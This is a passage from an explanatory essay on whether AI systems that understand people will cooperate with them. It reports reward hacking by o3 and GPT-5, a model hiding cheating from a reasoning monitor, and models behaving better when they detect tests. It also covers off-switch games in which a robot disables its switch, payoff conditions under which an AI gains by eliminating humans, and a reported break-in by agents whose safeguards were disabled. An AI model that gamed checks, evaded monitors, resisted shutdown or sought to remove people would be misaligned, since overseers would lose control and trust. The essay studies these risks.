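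Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science, and he said this changed some of their views. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Because language ability came first, builders now start with a model that can already interpret "do what we mean" and train its behaviour afterwards, which weakens Bensinger's objection about the first version of a system.

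Soares replied that answering moral questions had never been the hard part. A model may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but designers need to identify concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them. He suggested that the difficulty starts where people can no longer judge an outcome by looking at it, because a machine could then search for plans that only look good to the people judging them.

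A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model judges plans correctly 999 times in 1,000, but the thousandth is a terrible plan to which it gives the highest possible score. A plan picked at random is then very unlikely to be a disaster. If a system generates 1,000 independent plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of these traps is among them is

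1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 percent

With 5,000 plans, it is about 99 percent. The search now selects for the judge's errors, even though the judge is no worse than before. Real errors are rarely this extreme or independent, and a second, different judge could catch some of them.

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better-than-human moral judgement, because Yudkowsky's essay had described the judgements of an ordinary person. This is a fair complaint about the essay. But human-level judgement is safe in daily life partly because nobody is searching for its mistakes. Ordinary people rarely choose from thousands of plans that a machine has selected for their appeal.

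Yudkowsky objected that a value function has to exist physically somewhere. If a person supplies the ratings by pressing a button, a machine that maximises the ratings can drug the person or take over the button. A language model acting as the judge would have the same problem, since another system could tamper with it. Soares added that he did not think the "value learning" problem was all that hard if designers could point a machine at what careful people would want. He thought most of the difficulty was in pointing a machine at anything at all.

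More than a year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected a general system to follow its stated goal rigidly to an extreme, but that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This claim is stronger than his original one about rating outcomes, and experiments can test it.

### Knowing, telling and acting

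The dispute mixes three claims about such a system: that it knows what people want, that it will tell them when they ask, and that it does what they want. Barnett's 2023 argument depends mostly on the first two. The fourth premise requires a system to hold back when it should, but not to tell anyone what they want.

In the rough formula for expected harm, *a* was the chance that a system acts on a gap in its objective instead of checking. It can be split further. If *k* is the chance that the system recognises the gap, and *c* the chance that it then holds back or asks, then

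*a* = 1 − *k* × *c*

A system that never recognises gaps has *a* = 1. As *k* approaches 1, there is less room for better understanding to reduce *a*, which then depends almost entirely on *c*. Even a system that recognises every gap has to hold back 95 percent of the time to act on only one gap in twenty.

An early experiment suggests that training affects *c* separately from knowledge. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on examples written by people and on people's rankings of the models' answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more about people than GPT-3 did, but it had learned to use what it knew to do what people asked.

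Training can also make a model behave in ways that conflict with what it knows. For about a year, one user asked ChatGPT every week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it always produced rhymes, though in separate conversations it could explain which words rhymed. An older, less capable model without the same training wrote an unrhymed poem on request. OpenAI probably didn't want ChatGPT to ignore the request. The likely cause is that the ratings used in training, a proxy for what people wanted, favoured rhyming verse, so the model learned to rhyme even when it understood a request not to.

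Training also affects whether a system will tell people what it knows. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and sometimes wrote that it was about to cheat on a coding task. A second model that read this reasoning caught much of the cheating. When the researchers trained the first model not to express such thoughts, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Honest reports let people intervene, but training a model against reporting certain thoughts can make its reports less informative.

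### Models that cheat and admit it

The clearest evidence that a model can know what people mean and still not do it comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 and other leading models cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 was asked to make a program run faster without changing its results. Instead, it searched the memory of the running test, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the software needed to measure time accurately.

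How often o3 did this depended on the setting. METR found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broad set of software tasks, or 0.7 percent. On a set of AI research tasks, it found 39 cases in 128 runs, or about 30 percent. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring program, which made flaws easier to find. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its cheating matched the user's intentions, the model answered no all ten times.

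Those ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the problem. They are weaker evidence that it recognised it while working, because a question about the user's intentions hints that something may be wrong. But a model that gives the right answer when prompted could still help with correction, since the user or another copy of the model could ask the question before accepting the work.

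This differs somewhat from the failure that Yudkowsky's wishes and the broom illustrate, because the user's instruction was clear and o3 showed no sign of misreading it. A likely explanation is that developers had trained the model on many automatically scored tasks, some of which rewarded cheating. The misspecified objective would then be the training score, not the user's request. Barnett can be right that models rarely misread instructions, even if the older worry about incomplete objectives still applies to training. This also counts against Loosemore's hope, since a flexible network that weighs many considerations at once still learned to exploit a score.

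Davis said he would reconsider if certain kinds of AI system inherently drifted towards the single-minded pursuit of their own purposes, though he thought this wildly unlikely. METR's results fall well short of showing this, since the model that cheated in almost a third of the research runs cheated in fewer than one in a hundred of the other runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, made cheating easier to identify. It altered the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. On one version built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated, 76 percent of the time. But on a set of simpler problems, firmly telling GPT-5 to stop and report any contradiction cut its cheating from about 90 percent to about 1 percent.

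That improvement matters because a fixed optimiser, such as the hospital program, would not respond to a request to respect the spirit of its task. But such requests don't work reliably. In other tests in 2025, o3 often cheated even after being told not to. Users also have to expect a problem to warn against it, and the harms in the argument come from things that nobody thought to say.

Developers have also reduced the behaviour through training. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65 percent less likely than its earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The company was measuring its own products, but outside testers also found less of this behaviour in Claude Opus 4 than in Sonnet 3.7. The overall trend is less clear, because stronger models hacked less in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in tests by Zhong and colleagues.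 The tests offer different opportunities to cheat, and developers can train against a known form of cheating without removing the tendency behind it.

### Measuring the gap between a request and a result

Most of these experiments involve code, which software can score automatically. Everyday requests leave more unsaid. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan borrowed an example from computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A competent person fills in what the speaker left out or asks for clarification. Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring how far an AI agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

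An agent can go wrong in at least two ways. It may follow the words of a request but miss their meaning, as when someone asks for coffee and it buys a coffee plantation. Or it may achieve what the user wanted but do damage along the way, as when it books a seat on a full flight by breaking into the airline's database. Both failures can occur in the same task.

Their tests would include tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and would give the same request in contexts that call for different actions. They would also vary the software around the model, because it determines which tools the model can use and how much it can do without permission. Testers would weight failures by the harm they cause. Otherwise, an agent that mishandled 20 trivial requests in 100 would score worse than one that made a single mistake but emptied a bank account. They would also have to measure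 useful work, since an agent could avoid every bad shortcut by refusing or asking endless questions.

The coefficient is still a proposal, with no formula or published scores. It would also combine failures with different causes. An agent that buys the plantation because it misunderstood the user needs better knowledge, whereas one that knew the user would be horrified needs different training. Testers could begin to separate the two by asking the agent afterwards what the user would have wanted, as METR did with o3.

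The damage sometimes extends beyond a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack the company.

Putting the measured rates into the formula gives a rough estimate of how much understanding now protects people. If a narrow system acts on every gap and a general one does so in 30 percent of cases, as o3 did on METR's research tasks, the narrow system makes the error about 3.3 times as often. At GPT-5's rate of 76 percent, the ratio is only 1.3. METR's broader set of tasks would give a ratio of about 136, but this is misleading because many of those runs may have offered no visible way to cheat. If the two systems' objectives were equally incomplete, a general system with four times the reach would outweigh a ratio of 3.3, even if both were equally easy to correct.

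These rates come from coding tests that made cheating tempting, and a model may cheat less often when a person would be hurt. A firm instruction also brought GPT-5's rate on the simpler problems down to about one in a hundred, which would raise the ratio to about 100. A direct comparison would give a narrow optimiser and a language model the same incomplete objective, such as reducing the hospital's waiting times, and the same power to reassign nurses.

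## Whether a model of cooperation makes a system cooperate

Experiments with a cooking game come close to such a comparison, because they keep the task fixed and change how the system learns to work with a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for every soup, so neither gains by working against the other, and the difficulty is in coordinating their actions.

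### Practising with copies and practising with people

Some of the 2019 agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Another learned by playing with a simple human model, a network that the researchers had trained to imitate recorded pairs of people playing in each of five kitchens. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

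The agents that had practised with copies did very well with copies but were inflexible with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and they kept colliding with a person who went the other way until the person gave in. In another kitchen, they used only the upper pot and stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the lower one.

Self-play works in chess and Stratego because an opponent's mistakes don't hurt the program. When both players share one score, a mistake by either hurts both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent takes a path that gives each player a score of 8 if the person makes the best reply. The person replies differently, and both get 1, the lowest score in the game. An agent that had expected the mistake could have chosen another path.

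However, the human model may not have caused the improvement. It behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it may simply have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens. Jha and colleagues later did much the same. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues found agents could work effectively with people after practising only with copies of themselves, as long as they practised in many different kitchens.

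Zhang and colleagues then varied the partners as well. They trained a population of agents in many kitchens, kept copies from early and late in training so that some were less skilled, and trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next action. In two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher with 73 human players than five other kinds of agent did, and the players rated it the most adaptable. Agents trained the same way but without the prediction task did worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

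This agent was trained without human data. It needed a model of its partner, but it could learn one from partners that were not people. The result does not apply to every kind of cooperation, because the conventions in a kitchen are mostly about who stands where, and a person can work them out by watching. The conventions of a language would be much harder to work out that way.

Other recent work supports the value of varied partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a search for simulated partners that are difficult for an agent to work with, and reports that practice with them improved the agent's cooperation with real people. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates its teammate's type and adjusts during the game.

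All these experiments measure skill at cooperating, not willingness. The agent gets the same points as its partner, so it can do well only by helping the partner score. It may fail to help when the partner wants something the score doesn't count. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with many different partners still added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had varied in their habits and skill but had all wanted the same soup. The proposed remedy was to include partners with other preferences, which works only for preferences the designers think of.

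### Putting the person's goal into the game

An *assistance game* deals with this problem by making the person's goal something the system has to discover. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which a person and a robot both receive rewards according to the person's reward function, but the robot does not know at first what that function is. If θ stands for the person's goal, both players try to maximise

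E[ Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>H</sup>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>R</sup>; θ) ]

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*, the two *a* terms are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Only the person knows θ. In the kitchen, θ would include the person's wish for tomatoes, and every tomato they picked up would be evidence of it. Knowledge of people then affects which plan scores highest, but it could not do so in the hospital program because the proxy was fixed.

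For years, researchers could solve games of this kind only if they had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan in a world based on Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

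An assistant trained with a standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, separates predicting from acting. One part of its network predicts the finished house, another predicts the person's next action, and a search uses both predictions to choose a move. Working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

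The assistant also needed a realistic human model to practise with. Simulated people who maximised their reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Networks that imitated recordings of five real players predicted better but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning, as the strongest Diplomacy agents had done, gave the best results.

Human participants in a study rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with the full method that companies use to train chatbots from people's ratings, so it is unclear whether assistance games would produce better chatbots.

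One of their side experiments bears on whether a model of cooperation is enough to make a system cooperate. To make learning easier, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed or removed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could do the work. This could happen without any change to the assistant's model of people. An assistant that can predict where the person is about to place a block could use that prediction to get in the way.

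The Minecraft game also has an advantage over real tasks because its plan contains everything that matters. A pump program in an assistance game could learn how much its engineers value cheap electricity, but it could learn to take a hospital into account only if some possible value of θ involved hospitals.

A system can also help people without working out what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a programming assistant that writes only the text it can predict with confidence, such as routine code, and helps by leaving the design decisions to the person. It needs a fairly thin model of people, one that predicts what they usually write next, and does not try to infer their goals.

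### When a system has a reason to wait

The argument's fourth premise also requires a system to hold back when it might be wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It can also disable the switch, which amounts to carrying out the plan without asking.

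Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know the plan's value.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the person's decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the person permits the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If *U* is the plan's value and the person always decides correctly, waiting yields max(*U*, 0) on average, which is never less than the robot could get by acting or by switching itself off. But waiting gains nothing if the robot is already certain of *U*.

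The result therefore needs a robot that is uncertain about its objective and a person who is competent. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

At *e* = 0.1 this is 4.6, so the robot should still wait. Above about 0.43, it does better by switching itself off.

The robot can also stop deferring once it is confident enough. Suppose that the person is wrong one time in ten, and let *p* be the robot's probability that the plan is good. Waiting is then better than acting only while *p* is below about 0.95. The robot starts at 0.6, and the person's approval of the plan raises *p* to about 0.93. If the person independently approves another plan that the robot knows to have the same value, *p* rises to 0.99. From then on, the robot expects to do better by not asking, because the expected loss from the person's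 mistakes is greater than the expected loss from acting without approval.

A better model of people can make a system defer less, because part of understanding people is knowing how often they are wrong. Published analyses of the off-switch game support this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational, while a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

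Yudkowsky has long made this objection, which he calls "fully updated deference". A system that asks people questions only to learn what they want will stop asking once its confidence in its conclusions is high enough. If those conclusions are right, people lose little, since the system does what they want and avoids some of their mistakes. The danger is that the system becomes confident in a wrong conclusion. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in how designers specify the possible objectives can remove a system's reason to obey a shutdown command.

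The pump program shows how this could happen. Suppose it is unsure only how the company weighs electricity against wear on the pipes. An engineer stops it from lowering the pressure in the hilltop district because there is a hospital there. No weighting of electricity and wear explains the order, so the program concludes that the engineer has made a mistake. Every further correction makes the engineer seem less reliable and gives the program less reason to wait next time. The program is uncertain about its objective, as the off-switch game requires, but none of the objectives it considers includes the hospital.

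*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI system can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. In the example above, suppose the robot can tell whether the plan is good but the person can't. On average the plan is worth −2, so a rational person always switches the robot off. When the robot sees that the plan is good, it gets 10 by acting and nothing by waiting. Acting is good for the person if the robot has seen correctly, but a robot with a faulty sensor would follow the same reasoning. They could avoid the conflict if the robot could show the person its evidence.

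Outside such games, a system may have settled preferences and nothing left to learn from the person who presses the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley about such agents, which applies when their preferences are consistent, do not depend on which options are available, and do not treat tampering with the button as good or bad in itself. The agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Designers who want to avoid both behaviors need something other than ordinary preferences about results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes making a system's preferences about outcomes independent of its preferences about shutdown.

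### Whether understanding cooperation is a reason to cooperate

The robot in the off-switch game wants what is best for the person because its designers assumed that it does, so the game doesn't show whether a system with other aims would cooperate. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligence itself leads to cooperation. Other agents' help is useful for almost any goal, and agents tend to withhold help from those who exploit them. A sufficiently intelligent system should therefore recognise that cooperating serves its own goals, whatever they are.

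Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, told Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that cooperation is more efficient than combat, because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things from one another. He also thinks he has a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate system with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself. But he has tried and failed to convince himself that a system that starts out "kind of nasty" would become compassionate too.

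Goertzel's argument from efficiency concerns how much a group of cooperating agents can achieve. It does not specify who belongs to the group, so advanced AI systems might cooperate very well with one another and have little use for people. He also does not think a system must be highly intelligent to be dangerous. He told Shapira that "subhuman AI could kill everybody", for instance if someone connected faulty code to the most powerful weapons. This supports the premise about a narrow system's reach, although his example involved a coding assistant, which is a broad system.

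The *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard model from game theory, makes Waser's reasoning precise. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game changes this. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that both players cooperate until one defects, after which the other defects forever. Cooperating is then worth 3 in every round, while defecting is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

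3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Two selfish players can therefore keep cooperating if they care enough about the future. They don't have to, because mutual defection is also stable, and a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to do anything else.

This model assumes that the victim of a defection is still there to retaliate. Suppose instead that one player can defect and remove the other at the same time, and then earns *W* in every later round alone. The condition for cooperating becomes

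3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ*W* / (1 − δ)

or δ ≥ 2 / (5 − *W*).

| Earnings per round alone (*W*) | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | none |

At *W* = 3, the formula would require δ to equal 1, meaning the player does not discount the future at all. When *W* is above 3, a more patient player gains even more by removing the other. If *W* is 4, a player with δ = 0.9 can expect 30 from cooperating and 41 from removing the other. With δ = 0.99, the figures are 300 and 401. A player who understands cooperation perfectly will calculate this correctly and defect.

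In practice, removal would take resources and could fail. If an attempt fails half the time and failure leads to permanent retaliation, then with *W* at 4 the attacker expects an average of 2.5 per round after the attempt, and cooperation is possible again for δ of at least 0.8. People can therefore make cooperation more attractive by being hard to remove and by keeping the ability to respond. Today's AI systems would also earn very little alone, because people supply their electricity, build their chips and repair their data centres. *W* would rise if machines took over those jobs.

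A narrow system such as the pump program isn't a player in this game. It has no representation of retaliation, so threats and promises can't influence it. People can bargain with a system that has a model of cooperation, which is a real advantage, but the bargain lasts only as long as each side has something to gain from the other.

### Language models in cooperation games

In a 2025 study by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, language models that reasoned more cooperated less, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence leads to cooperation. They used a public-goods game in which each player can keep 100 points or put them into a pool. The pool doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. In a group of four, a player gets back only 50 points from their own contribution of 100, but all four end up with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

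OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, contributed 96 percent of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20 percent of the time. The two models differ in other ways, but prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step or to reflect on its answer also lowered its contributions. In further games, reasoning models were less willing to punish players who had behaved unfairly. Groups with more reasoning models earned less in repeated games.

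David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar in 2025 in a repeated public-goods game where models could choose whether to join a group whose members could punish free-riders. Some ordinary language models reached and sustained high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models of the o1 series struggled to cooperate.

The reasoning models probably understood the game. Keeping the points is the textbook answer to a single round, and o1 may have treated the task as a puzzle with a correct solution. Nobody gains or loses anything real from points in a text game, and these models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiments therefore do not establish how a current model would treat people when something important is at stake, but they are evidence against the idea that more reasoning by itself brings more cooperation.

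In the same year, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, varying the chance that a game would end after each round. This chance plays the same role as the discount factor, since a game likely to end soon leaves little time for retaliation. The models often reasoned explicitly about how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile groups, where doing so greatly reduced their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to restore cooperation after a defection. All these models could evidently follow the logic of the game. The differences probably come from how each company trained its models, which again suggests that a system's knowledge of cooperation does not determine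 how it acts.

### The case for mutual benefit

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that people and AI systems will have little to fight over. Animals evolved by competing for food, territory and mates, which produced a drive to dominate. Language models have no such history, because developers and users select them for being useful. They also learn from human writing, which mostly condemns murder and theft, so their most probable continuations tend to be ones that people would accept. Heylighen expects people and AI to work together in a worldwide network in which each makes up for the other's limitations. He thinks that gaining new knowledge requires acting in the world, which no AI system could do well enough on its own. In terms of the repeated game, he expects *W* to stay low.

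Heylighen's evidence about language models is weaker than his account of evolution. A model that completes "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation has learned what people think, but o3's cheating on scored tasks showed that a model can still act against what it has learned. Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure leads to reward hacking. A system can also resist being switched off without an evolved drive to survive. In the off-switch game, a robot that is confident in its plan disables the switch because it assigns the plan a higher value than stopping.

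Heylighen also argues that a machine with one overriding goal could never become powerful enough to threaten humanity, because the number of possible plans grows too fast to examine them all. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. People and language models cope, he says, because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, whereas a machine with a single goal couldn't narrow down its options this way.

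AlphaZero pursues only one goal, winning, yet it has learned which moves are worth considering. Learned judgement about relevance can therefore serve a single goal as well as many, at least within a narrow domain. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, and says that obsession with one goal would confine a system to a very small niche. If he is right, single-minded optimisers will be narrow, which fits the argument that narrow systems are the dangerous ones. The harm such a system could do would then depend on its niche, and would be greater if it ran a city's water supply than if it played chess.

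A different case for mutual benefit relies on trade. Even if AI systems became better than people at everything, both sides could gain if each concentrated on what it did least badly compared with the other. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that the law should let advanced AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that they would have something to lose from conflict. This amounts to raising the payoff for cooperation. If that payoff is *C* instead of 3, the condition for cooperating becomes

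δ ≥ (5 − *C*) / (5 − *W*)

With *C* at 4 and *W* at 3, cooperation is possible whenever δ is at least 0.5, whereas with *C* at 3 it was impossible. But *C* still has to be larger than *W*, and the gains from trade have to exceed the cost of supporting the other side. When tractors and lorries became cheaper than horses, people kept far fewer horses, even though horses could work as well as before. People are harder to displace because they own the land and power stations and can change the law, but only while AI systems cannot take those advantages away.

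## How a model of people can make a system more dangerous

An AI system that understood people well might take those advantages away without force, for example by persuading the owners of power stations to hand over control. The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI, makes the most direct case against the idea that knowledge of people makes a system safer. It distinguishes what people would want on reflection from how they judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving something that looks good after a limited inspection. A model of people predicts those judgements, which are only a proxy for what people want.

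### Why passing an audit proves less

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, the transit planner designs a network for a new city. Its operators are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The operators must then decide whether to use the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

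If the system knows about trains and journeys but not about its inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. A system that has also learned what people approve of can also pass by producing a bad design with flaws that inspectors tend to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers, and whose score may rise without much more knowledge of the subject.

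Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the share of the system's designs that are good, *g* the chance that a good design passes inspection, and *b* the chance that a bad one does. The chance that a design is good, given that it passed, is

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In the following invented cases, inspectors pass 90 percent of good designs.

| System | Good designs before inspection | Bad designs that pass | Good designs among those that pass |
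|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Human model | 50% | 80% | 53% |
| Human model, better designer | 89% | 80% | 90% |
| No human model, worse designer | 20% | 10% | 69% |

In the second row, the inspection provides almost no information. But the last two rows show that the argument does not settle which system to prefer. A planner that knows what passengers want may produce many more good designs to begin with, which can make up for a weaker audit.

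Inspectors must also know what to look for to keep the pass rate for bad designs low. If they rely on the same passenger records as the planner, they will overlook the same would-be passengers. The audit argument is therefore weakest for harms nobody thought of, which are the ones a misspecified objective is most likely to cause.

An early experiment showed that a language model can learn to win people's approval without producing the best work. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a small language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Hired labellers compared four summaries at a time, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. After 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Only 2.5 percent of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7 percent in human-written summaries.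 The labellers strongly preferred the model's summaries, but the researchers thought the human ones captured the message better. OpenAI concluded that the labellers had found a quick rule of picking whatever copied the source.

The same labellers would have rated this model highly in an audit. The researchers noticed the problem because they judged the summaries themselves. The harm was slight, since copied sentences are usually true. The researchers counted 29 of 30 news summaries as accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before.

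More recent models can also recognise when they are taking a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that new training had reduced covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it did. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. A pump program that models only pipes and pressure could not distinguish a test from real use unless the data differed in a way it could measure.

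### Errors that draw on what people want

In their argument from bugs, Kumar and Garrabrant consider a team that has a sound theory of safe AI but makes a mistake in implementing it. The resulting system will be close to the intended design but not identical to it, so nearby designs need to be safe as well. A bug can change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, so if the system knows a great deal about what people value, its mistakes can depend on that knowledge.

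Suppose a system raises its objective *z* standard deviations above average, and the objective has a correlation of ρ with what people want. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, the expected result for people is ρ × *z* standard deviations above average. A bug that reverses the objective's sign changes this to −ρ × *z*. With *z* = 3, if the objective closely tracks what people want (ρ = 0.9), the expected result is +2.7 when the system works and −2.7 when it has the bug. If the objective has little to do with what people want (ρ = 0.1), the figures are +0.3 and −0.3.

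If one system in a hundred has the bug, the higher correlation still gives a much better average result, about 2.6 compared with 0.3. This is compatible with Kumar and Garrabrant's conclusion, which is only that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely. Whether the better average is worth that risk depends on whether people could recover from such an outcome.

A bug of this kind occurred in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, while a version of the model was learning to write cheerful text. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but OpenAI explained that the bug also reversed a term that kept the model close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered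 the problem only when training had finished.

The incident fits the argument well, since the training process had come to use the labellers' low ratings as a guide to what to produce. It did no lasting damage because the model was still in training and could only write text. OpenAI suggested letting any labeller halt the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

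However, a system with a reversed objective can be dangerous even if it has no model of people. The drug-discovery program represented only molecules, but the toxicity score that its makers deliberately reversed tracked something that matters very much to people. In the simple model, the danger comes from ρ, and a narrow system can have a high ρ if its task is important enough.

Manipulation is the risk that depends most on a human model. A system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn the first into the second. They also point out that a system that cares about human values gives outsiders something to threaten. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening to hurt people if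 the system that controls the money doesn't care about them.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise two more speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. And since people pursue goals, a system that learns to predict people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human models make this only slightly more likely.

### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

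By 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the strongest reason to avoid human models was one the essay had left out. He told Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, in a discussion published in Bensinger's *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), that he worried mainly that overseers would be unable to tell a system that models people from one that manipulates them. He was less worried that a system that models people would spontaneously start manipulating them.

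Garrabrant thought that, with perhaps 20 years of work, people might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it was reasoning about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. If engineers found that the pump program had begun to represent their working habits, they could treat this as a warning and stop the program. They could not apply the same rule to an assistant that arranges meetings, because it has to predict what people will do.

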